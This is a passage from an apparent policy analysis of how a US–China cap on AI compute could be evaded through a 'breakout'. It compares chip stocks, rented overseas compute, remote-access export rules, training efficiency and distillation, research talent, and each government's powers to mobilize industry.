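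The largest plans are in the Gulf. Egan describes a 2025 agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If each chip equals 2.5 H100e, as a B200 does, a year's imports would total 1.25 million H100e, more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese offshore compute. If the finished campus used as much power per H100e as Colossus 2, it could run about 4 million H100e. These were still plans when Egan wrote, and the two governments were working out the security terms.

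### The rules on remote access in late 2026

Until November 2026, American law mostly did not restrict rented compute. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security decided that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

A Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world if the sender knows the data center will supply a "significant" volume of compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions."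 The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on social media and shopping sites.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. A Chinese tenant just below it would take 39 days to do 10^24 FLOP and more than a year to do 10^25. Data centers that work together over a network count as one. The rule also covers an owner who starts serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive.

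The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but American companies are exempt if the sellers report the shipments. It therefore protects American expansion in Southeast Asia while restricting Chinese expansion. Reuters reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic chips. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) cites one industry source who said that up to half of the future data center capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might never materialize.

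Congress has not finished its own version. On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government apply export controls to remote use of American technology if that use could pose a serious risk to national security (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). As of mid-November, only the House had passed the bill, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, has since backed adding several bills on chip sales to China to the year-end defense package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). That package could also include the remote-access bill.

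The Act would still matter now that the rule exists, because the rule controls the movement and use of chips, while the Act would give the government clear authority over access itself. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill for this reason but argues that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly.

Other measures aim to identify the customers. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed that cloud companies identify their foreign customers, but ChinaTalk still treats this as unfinished. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse but not require them to, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Existing rules are stricter for some chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a January 2026 rule on H200 sales requires applicants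 to list remote users with ties to China and several other countries. The November rule requires overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users.

### Who could cut off the chips?

If China broke out of the cap, the owner of a rented cluster could act fastest, by closing the tenant's account. An American owner such as Oracle would have to obey an order from Washington. A neocloud in Singapore might hesitate, and Alibaba would not cut off its own sites. If a Chinese company's engineers ran the cluster themselves, the owner might have to turn off the power instead.

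The host government could force an unwilling owner to act. In November 2026, the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies. Within about a day, Malaysia's trade ministry had arranged for data center operators to be told not to host or serve them, Mustaffa reports. The government had already said that data centers must comply with the American chip rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Washington has strong leverage, because countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter chip controls under the November rule. But Malaysia would find it much harder to act against ByteDance and Alibaba in a crisis than against seven small companies, and China is one of its largest foreign investors, after the United States.

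Chip suppliers have less immediate power. Nvidia told its Southeast Asian partners that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026), but a suspension affects only future chips. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips have no kill switch. It could refuse repairs and software updates, which would hurt a year-long run more than a week-long one.

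Cutting the network link would stop engineers in China from controlling a run, though a team on site could continue it. The link would also have to be cut before the model left the country. A model the size of LongCat, with 1.6 trillion weights at two bytes each, takes up 3.2 terabytes, which would fit on a few hard drives. The same 10-gigabit connection could carry it to China in about 43 minutes.

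Police could seize a site and stop the work completely, provided the chips were still there. But China might quietly bring chips home before breaking out, and foreign governments could not easily reach them there. The gap in Megaspeed's records suggests that tens of thousands of chips could disappear before anyone acted.

China can therefore use rented compute in peacetime but can't rely on it in a long breakout. It could still help in a short one, because under a run limit as low as the MIRI draft's, a large rented cluster could finish a forbidden run before the owner or the host government noticed. Chinese companies could also use rented chips for experiments before the breakout and keep the results. Losing the chips would still hurt China, since any services running on them would have to stop or move to chips at home.

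American-owned sites abroad are safer for the United States because the US government has authority over their owners and the main chip suppliers are American. Host countries could still cut the sites' electricity or occupy the buildings, and the Gulf sites are within range of Iranian missiles. If the United States lost every foreign site, it would still have about 14.4 million H100e at home. Losing access to foreign sites would deprive China of more than a third of the compute it can use. American companies own part of that compute, so some of it might pass to American users.

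### Location, owner or user

A stock limit needs a rule for assigning chips to countries. If Oracle owns the chips in Johor and ByteDance rents them, they count as Malaysian by location, American by owner and Chinese by user. The table applies each rule to the whole stock, using a world total of 20 million H100e and ChinaTalk's figures for China.

| Counting rule | United States | China | US lead |
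|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 14.4 million | 1.8 million | 8 to 1 |
| Owner | at least 14.2 million | about 1.8 million | about 8 to 1 or more |
| User | up to 17.2 million | 2.8 million | up to 6 to 1 |

The American figure by owner covers only the five largest owners, and China's leaves out any chips its companies own abroad. The American figure by user assumes that American companies could use every chip that Chinese companies don't. The exact numbers are uncertain, but counting by user clearly raises China's total by more than half.

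If a stock limit allowed each country 2 million H100e and counted chips by location, China would comply without giving up anything and could keep renting a million more abroad. American companies could comply by moving more than 12 million H100e to other countries, so the limit would be nearly useless unless those countries also accepted limits. Counting chips by owner would prevent American companies from complying this way, but the chips that China rents would not count toward its limit.

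Counting compute by user would require China to give up 800,000 H100e. If it gave up only rented chips, it would lose a lot of compute that is useful in peacetime but little that it could depend on in a breakout. If it kept the better chips abroad and scrapped older ones at home, its breakout capacity would fall much further. For example, if China had a million H100e at home and a million abroad, losing access to the chips abroad would lengthen a run of 10^27 FLOP from 15 days to 29, with chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed.

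Users are also harder to count than buildings, because a customer can rent chips for an hour or hide its identity by renting through another company. Negotiators could avoid some of these problems by counting a rented chip against both the owner's country and the user's. The Johor cluster would then use up part of both countries' limits, which would discourage American companies from renting to Chinese ones and push China toward chips it controls at home.

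## Can efficient training make up for fewer chips?

A country that is short of chips can also break out faster by training more efficiently. Better methods lower F, the total FLOP of the forbidden run in the breakout formula, and halving F saves as much training time as doubling the number of chips. Chinese companies have a reputation for efficient training because several of their strong models seem to have needed about a tenth of the training compute of American rivals. How much this would help in a breakout depends on whether American companies know the same methods and on how much the Chinese companies gained by copying American models.

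### How fast the required compute falls

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by the compute it takes to train a model to a fixed level of ability. The most frequently cited estimate, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, is that this amount falls about threefold a year. In February 2026, Ho gave a higher best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* of about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. He thinks much of the gain comes from better training data rather than new algorithms.

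The range is so wide partly because companies rarely disclose their training compute. One common method is to pick a level of ability, find successive models that reached it with less compute, and fit a line, often through only a few points. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that this can go badly wrong. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Naively compounding that monthly gain over a year would imply that training became 5^12, or about 244 million, times more efficient.

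Researchers also measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how much less compute later models need to match an existing model's ability. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds the data and model size fixed and finds that efficiency improves only 1.6-fold a year. The catch-up figure suits a country trying to match its rival. A breakout would probably aim for a model stronger than any that exists, so a lower figure is a safer assumption.

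Any of these rates would erode a limit on the size of training runs. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP could, after two years, match one that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. At tenfold a year, it could match one that took 10^26 FLOP. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that even small unmonitored clusters could eventually train dangerous models.

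But a cap might slow efficiency gains too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, the total efficiency gain would exceed 20,000-fold, and most of it would come from just two innovations that work better in larger runs. This estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. If it is right, some of the measured progress came from building bigger models and would stop under a limit on the size of training runs. That progress would resume when a country broke out, and the country able to do the largest run would gain the most.

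### A threefold gain against a threefold shortage

Suppose country A has 300,000 H100e, country B has 100,000, and both reach 40 percent of their chips' rated speed. Training the forbidden model takes 10^27 FLOP with ordinary methods, or a third of that with a more efficient method. The table shows how long each country would train.

| Who has the better method | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
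| Neither | 98 days | 293 days |
| Only B | 98 days | 98 days |
| Both | 33 days | 98 days |

B's method exactly makes up for its shortage of chips until A learns it. After that, A is again three times as fast as B. B still trains its model in a third of the time it would otherwise have needed, which matters to anyone worried about the model itself, but the method no longer helps B keep up with A.

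The American lead in chips is more than threefold. To offset an eightfold lead, China's training methods would have to be almost two years ahead if efficiency improves threefold a year, or 11 months ahead if it improves tenfold. Methods rarely stay secret that long. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months.

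But a breakout could be over sooner than that. If China kept a method secret until it broke out, a Chinese training run of a few weeks might finish before American engineers could learn of the method, test it and start a new run.

### What Chinese companies have trained

DeepSeek made the strongest case for Chinese efficiency with its V3 model in December 2024. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* says V3 beat Meta's Llama 3 with a tenth of the compute, and attributes this to three techniques: compressing what the model stores about earlier text, using only a few of the model's weights for each token, and training the model to predict several tokens at once. DeepSeek then built its reasoning model R1 on V3, for a total of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of Epoch AI's guess for OpenAI's o1.

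The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 models, along with their scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. Its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139.3 |
| Grok 4 (xAI, US) | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.3 |
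| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, US) | August 2025 | 4.9 | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, US) | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 |

Chinese companies have since trained larger models. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. The model uses 49 billion of its weights at a time, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports that DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token, its training took about 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as V3's. Moonshot's Kimi K3 took an estimated 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, almost six times as much as K2 Thinking eight months earlier. These companies train efficiently, but they also use more compute when they can get it.

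DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, a figure that excludes the experiments before the final run. Epoch AI finds that AI companies, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu, spend most of their compute on such experiments. If the final run uses a fifth of a project's compute, a country with 100,000 H100e that started from nothing would need 293 days for a 10^27 FLOP final run alone and about four years for the whole project.

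Under a run limit, a country could do most of the experiments legally before it broke out, as long as each one stayed small. A low stock limit would make that harder, since the experiments would compete with paying customers for chips. A country could also skip some experiments by reading about a method someone else had already tested.

### How many months behind?

Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. It measures the lag from when an American model reaches a given score to when the first Chinese model matches it.

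The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May 2026. It used a technique from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))**

CAISI used models' right and wrong answers to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, then compared the trends for the best American and Chinese models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 looked only two months behind. CAISI, by contrast, had committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that were not public. V4 was close to the best American model in mathematics but scored 44 percent on a private programming test, compared with the American model's 78 percent, so the private tests probably give a better picture of general ability.

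Kimi K3 reopened the question in July. It beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* reports a claim that the gap had narrowed to "a matter of weeks". But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the best recent models at cyberattack tasks. The lag seems to be weeks for some skills and much longer for others.

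Epoch AI also compares the best closed models with models whose weights anyone can download, the best of which are mostly Chinese. From January to May 2026, the downloadable models trailed by an average of four months, or eight points on Epoch's index. At the longer-run pace of 14 points a year, eight points would be about seven months, so the lag in months depends on how fast the leading models are improving. All of these measures cover only released models, and American companies may have stronger unreleased ones.

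### Distillation and the September accusation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes a Chinese project from 2024. University researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve an Alibaba model.

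Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, and by much more for a narrow skill such as mathematics. Smaller models learn less of the original model's ability. On a set of hard science questions, DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5 percent, while a model with 32 billion weights distilled from it scored 62.1 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent.

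In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. The three agencies' joint advisory (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, using resellers to get around regional blocks, and that the Chinese government was probably aware. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the value of the data.

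Some details of the accusation don't fit together. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September. They also say Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and K3 in mid-July, so that data can only have shaped the last stage of K3's training. These problems are a reason not to rely on the accusation for exact claims about particular models, though they don't refute it.

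Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at a meeting in Chengdu in July, AsiaOne reports. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. The Chinese government encourages distillation in industry, but the government documents Reuters reviewed contain no instruction for companies to copy American models. DeepSeek's V4 report describes in-house distillation and doesn't mention GPT or Claude as sources.

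One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A rough calculation supports the second view. The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Combined with efficiency gains of three- to tenfold a year, effective compute grows 15- to 50-fold a year. If distillation saves a factor of three, losing it would set a company back by three to five months. That is large relative to a seven-month lag, but most of the Chinese companies' progress would still have other causes.

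### What copying would be worth under a cap

Distillation can reduce the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, but Ho notes that it doesn't produce higher ability from the same compute. If a cap froze the leading American models, Chinese companies could use them to catch up with less compute. A country that broke out would be training a model stronger than any legal one, so it would have no stronger model to distill from and would need the full amount of compute for that last step.

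If American companies cut off access instead, the effect would be slower. Chinese companies would keep the answers they had already collected. Only about 4 billion tokens are needed to distill R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Chinese companies could also learn from their own best models and from American ones with public weights, but they would lose help with each new American advance. The techniques behind V3 and V4 would still work, since they don't depend on anyone else's model.

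### Scarcity or secrecy?

Some observers think a shortage of chips has made Chinese companies lastingly better at using them. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds that Chinese developers prioritize computationally efficient models. The table's comparison of Alibaba's Qwen3 with gpt-oss also supports this view. The two models came out within two weeks of each other and used almost the same compute, but Qwen3 scored nearly six points higher. Grok 4 used about a hundred times as much compute as either and scored only two points above Qwen3.

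These are weak tests. OpenAI gave gpt-oss away and may have left its best methods out of it, and Epoch AI thinks xAI's models were inefficient for their size. No one outside the companies knows how much compute was used to train most leading American models. CAISI found V4 cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks, but V4 ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive across the seven.

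The size of the lag is more informative. By the same calculation as above, a company with the leaders' methods but a tenth of their compute would be seven to ten months behind. That is close to the seven or eight months that Epoch AI and CAISI measured. If its methods were three times as efficient as the leaders', it would be about four or five months behind, which is closer to the recent figure for models with public weights. Chinese companies may therefore have an advantage in efficiency, but distillation alone could account for an advantage of that size.

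The best American companies are probably about as efficient as the best Chinese ones but publish less. New methods take many experiments to find, and most of the largest advances, including the Transformer and reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of compute. American engineers can also read DeepSeek's papers, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of their methods private. In a breakout, the United States could start with nearly everything China has published and whatever its own companies have kept secret. China could reduce that advantage by telling its companies to stop publishing, but it couldn't take back methods already released.

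## Which country has the researchers?

A breakout would need perhaps a few hundred people who have trained a large model, along with engineers to keep the chips running. American companies probably employ more of both than Chinese companies do. China now has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe combined, according to The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent*, but most AI researchers have never trained a large model.

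### The people a breakout needs

Most AI researchers are students, professors or company staff who work with fairly small models. A country with many such researchers will find more new methods over the years, but a breakout lasting months would end before most of that work became useful.

Far fewer people have run frontier training. They test designs on small models, predict which ones will still work at a much larger scale, and choose the data. During the main run, they watch for sudden jumps in the model's errors and decide whether to restart from an earlier saved copy. They learn much of this on the job, because companies rarely publish their failures.

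Cluster engineers connect the chips, write the software that divides work among them, and replace parts as they fail. They strongly affect how close the chips come to their rated speed. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei chips suggests that strong researchers alone are not enough to make a training run succeed.

A frontier project can have a small core team. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart, writing for the Hoover Institution in June 2026, counted 356 authors across DeepSeek's seven main papers, of whom only 31 appear on all seven. Author lists only roughly indicate how many people a project needs, but both countries clearly have enough people for at least one project of that size.

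The two countries differ more in experience. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would be roughly twice the estimated size of xAI's run for Grok 4, but about 40 times the estimated size of Moonshot's run for Kimi K3. If the forbidden model needed only 10^25 FLOP, several Chinese companies would already have experience with runs that large.

Inexperience causes longer delays when chips are scarce. If a team had to abandon a run of 10^27 FLOP halfway through and start again, with its chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed, it would lose about 15 days with 1,000,000 H100e but 147 days with 100,000.

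### Where researchers study and work

The most widely used counts of leading researchers are based on papers at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, traced where people who published there in 2019 and 2022 had studied and worked. The Economist did the same for 2025, using a random sample of 600 papers by almost 4,000 authors. These studies use the country of a person's first degree as a rough stand-in for nationality.

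| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | nearly half | half |
| Work in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Share of those with Chinese first degrees who stayed in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |

The Chinese lead in 2025 is less certain than the trend. Coauthors often work in the same country, so 4,000 authors on 600 papers give less information than 4,000 people picked separately. In the worst case, the sample is equivalent to 600 independent observations, and chance alone could produce a five-point gap, though not the change since 2019.

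China's researchers are also younger. The Economist cites figures from the data firm Digital Science showing that 47 percent of them are students, compared with about 30 percent in the West. These students will matter more in ten years than in a breakout next year.

### What the counts miss

Conference papers are a poor guide to who can train a frontier model. American companies publish less than Chinese ones, and Chinese scientists often need conference papers to get promoted. NeurIPS counts therefore probably understate the American share of people with frontier experience. They also leave out most cluster engineers, whose work seldom leads to a research paper.

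Future counts may have the opposite bias. In 2026, NeurIPS announced restrictions on who could take part, then apologized and blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers. The Wire China (2026) reports that CAST, an influential Chinese science association, still refuses to count papers from that year's conference when it assesses scientists. If Chinese researchers submit fewer papers as a result, China's share could fall even if no researchers have moved.

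Studies of company staff are more relevant to a breakout, but their results depend heavily on definitions. The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 had a degree from outside China. Johnston and Zegart found that only ten of the 31 people named on all seven DeepSeek papers had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Both findings could be right, because a person can work or visit abroad without taking a degree there, and the two groups may not be the same people. Of the 271 DeepSeek authors whose careers Johnston and Zegart could trace, 145 had never had a post outside China.

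### Staying and returning

American AI research relies heavily on people from China. Among NeurIPS authors at American institutions, the share whose first degree was Chinese rose from 27 percent in 2019 to about 35 percent in 2025, equal to the share whose first degree was American. According to a leaked staff list, half of the researchers at Meta's "superintelligence lab" were from China. The Economist found that 15 percent of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese institution, but its list included marketing and design staff.

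Most Chinese AI researchers who settle in the United States stay. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. But the few who return can matter a great deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot.

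Sheehan and Zhuang's study is a better guide to how many researchers would leave the United States than the DeepSeek study, which seems to contradict it, because Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in the United States and followed them forward. In the DeepSeek study, 70 percent of the authors who had worked in more than one country ended up in China, but Johnston and Zegart started with people who had written papers for a Chinese company, so they were bound to find many who had returned.

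The larger change is that fewer Chinese graduates go abroad. Chinese programs offer returning researchers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. American universities have also become less welcoming. Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about researchers' ties to China.

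### Visas and travel permits

The United States has also made it more expensive to hire from abroad. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners. A federal judge struck down the fee in June 2026. In August, the Department of Homeland Security proposed a fee of $103,265 on different legal grounds (Xinhua, *U.S. Homeland Security proposes H-1B fee exceeding 100,000 USD on new grounds*, 2026). Universities and some research organizations would be exempt. Trump then extended the original fee order to September 2027 (Sen, *Trump renews $100,000 H-1B fee for another year, targets layoffs*, 2026).

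A leading AI company could easily afford the proposed fee, which is about what it cost to build and equip three H100e at Colossus 2. The fee would be a heavier burden for startups, and it might discourage students who hope to work in the United States after they graduate. The Institute for Progress' *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) finds that most people with PhD-level AI expertise in the United States were born abroad.

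In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that China required leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before traveling abroad. Bloomberg reported that by September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed approval too.

China's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), which took effect that month, gives the government a broader power. Officials can bar citizens from leaving the country if those citizens break export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The regulation limits some other exit bans to three years but sets no limit for this one, and officials need not tell the person about the ban if doing so could affect national security. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist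 quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), thinks the rules could apply to a wide range of people.

These limits help China keep the experts it has, but they could also cause it to lose others. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious researchers may choose to leave early in their careers, before they become important enough to need permission.

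### Who would be excluded in a breakout?

Few people could change countries during a breakout lasting weeks. The more immediate risk is that the United States would exclude people who already work there. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered the company's own non-citizen employees, and Anthropic shut the models off for everyone (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

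A similar order during a breakout could do real damage, because staff who are barred from using a company's newest model can do little to help train its successor. Eighteen days is more than half the time a run of 10^27 FLOP would take on a million H100e. If the government excluded everyone with a Chinese degree, a team like GPT-5's would lose 15 percent of its members, and one like Meta's might lose half. An order that covered only Chinese citizens would exclude fewer people, since some of those with Chinese degrees have probably become US citizens.

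In January 2026, eleven US senators asked the energy secretary to bar Chinese citizens from the national laboratories (New Kerala, *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs*, 2026). They argued that vetting can't solve the security problem because Chinese law obliges citizens to help the country's intelligence services. But Khawam and Schnabel argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) that AI companies can protect their secrets and still recruit from abroad if they vet staff according to risk. A country planning a breakout would want to finish that vetting beforehand so that it doesn't add to mobilization time.

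China would lose less than the United States by excluding foreigners, since its leading companies seem to rely mostly on Chinese citizens. But Beijing might also distrust people with American connections. Eighty of DeepSeek's 356 authors have held a post at an American institution, and they are the most cited group among its staff.

Chinese researchers in the United States could also choose to leave, especially if they felt under suspicion or worried about relatives in China. If a breakout took years, their departure would weaken American research, and China might gain some of them. China's exit rules make a similar loss there less likely, and its government could make better use of the remaining experts by assigning them to a project.

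### AI systems as researchers

AI can already do part of this work. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that some large technology companies said AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code. As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. Models often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

This probably makes the broad pool of researchers less important first, because much of their work is writing code and running small experiments. Expertise in the largest runs may be harder to replace, since few such runs have taken place and companies keep the records private. But a company can give its own records to its models, which would help American companies more because they have done more large runs. Data centers will still need people to replace chips and cables.

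Where AI does replace people, the country with better models gains an advantage. DeepSeek's V4 Pro fell well short of the best American model on CAISI's private programming test, though Kimi K3 has since done better on some kinds of programming. China could use American models for research in peacetime, but Washington would probably try to cut off that access as soon as a breakout began.

The number of AI researchers a country can run depends on its chips. China's H20s help because they are better at running models than at training them. If each H20 counted as an H100 for this purpose, the American lead in domestic compute would fall from about eight to one to about five to one. Adding AI researchers brings diminishing returns, and in Gan's model a fivefold lead would make American research only a little over twice as fast. Chips that are running AI researchers also can't be used for the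 forbidden training run.

Even so, the supply of AI labor can grow much faster than the supply of people. The world's capacity to run AI agents can more than quadruple in a year, while a doctorate takes several years. In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited forecasts that AI research would be fully automated between 2028 and 2033. If that happens, China's many students may never give it the advantage that conference counts suggest.

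Under a run limit, both countries could keep using existing models to find better training methods, unless the agreement also restricted research. The MIRI draft would restrict it, with compliance checked partly through interviews with researchers. An equal stock limit would remove most of the American advantage in the number of AI models it could run as researchers, but not in their quality. Human experts would become more valuable again because there would be fewer chips to run those models, and a long cap would leave both countries with fewer people who had recently trained a frontier model.

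## Which government could mobilize its industry faster?

Mobilization time is how long a government takes to put chips, power and researchers to work on the forbidden model. The government has to decide to break out, find the legal authority, get control of enough chips and stop the other work on them. It then has to connect the sites and assign staff, probably in secret. China's government could give the orders sooner, but the United States could probably start a very large training run first, because a few American companies already control enough chips for one.

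### Who can give the order?

In China, a handful of Communist Party leaders could decide to mobilize industry, and no court would overrule them. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets officials requisition civilian property and assign adults to defense work once the legislature's standing committee has approved a mobilization. The Party also has less formal means, including committees inside the large technology companies. In 2021, a state-backed firm took a 1 percent stake and a board seat in a ByteDance subsidiary. Military–civil fusion, a policy that a commission under Xi Jinping has promoted since 2017, gives the armed forces further ties to private companies. These powers work quickly when officials want to stop something. In November 2020, regulators halted a share sale of about $34 billion by Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin.

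An American president can also decide quickly but needs to act under a law, mainly the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. Its Title I lets the president make companies accept defense contracts and put them ahead of other work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must first find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. AI chips would probably qualify. A pending bill would also require a declared emergency or disaster, but the president can declare a national emergency himself.

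A less obvious weakness of the Act is that most of its powers keep expiring. They lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress restored them only in November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of part of the stopgap law that took effect in September 2026, extends them only to December 11. The same law bars the Pentagon from spending the money it provides on new production, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress could fix both problems in days if it agreed with the president, but the two might disagree about a breakout.

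A compute cap would probably add its own legal obstacles. If Congress had banned large training runs to carry out the agreement, the president couldn't cancel the ban alone, and companies might refuse to break it. Treaties also often require notice before withdrawal. The United States gave six months' notice before leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

Lawsuits might take too long to stop a short breakout. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike. A district judge ruled against him after 21 days, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold the next day, and the Supreme Court didn't strike down the seizure until 55 days after it began. A million H100e could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in 29 days, about half that time.

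### What can Washington order a company to do?

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that the government routinely uses Title I of the Act to get its orders for existing products, including software, filled first. It has barely used its broader power to allocate goods and services since the Korean War. The law is least clear when the government demands a product that a company doesn't make. By default, the regulations let the company reject such an order, though the Commerce Department can direct otherwise.

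This distinction suggests that Washington could take over chips more easily than it could compel a company to train a model. Amazon and Microsoft already sell computing time, so an order for it would cover an existing service, while a forbidden model would be a new product. Rozenshtein expects that an objecting company would comply under protest, since refusal can be a crime, and ask a court to block the order temporarily, which the court might do within days.

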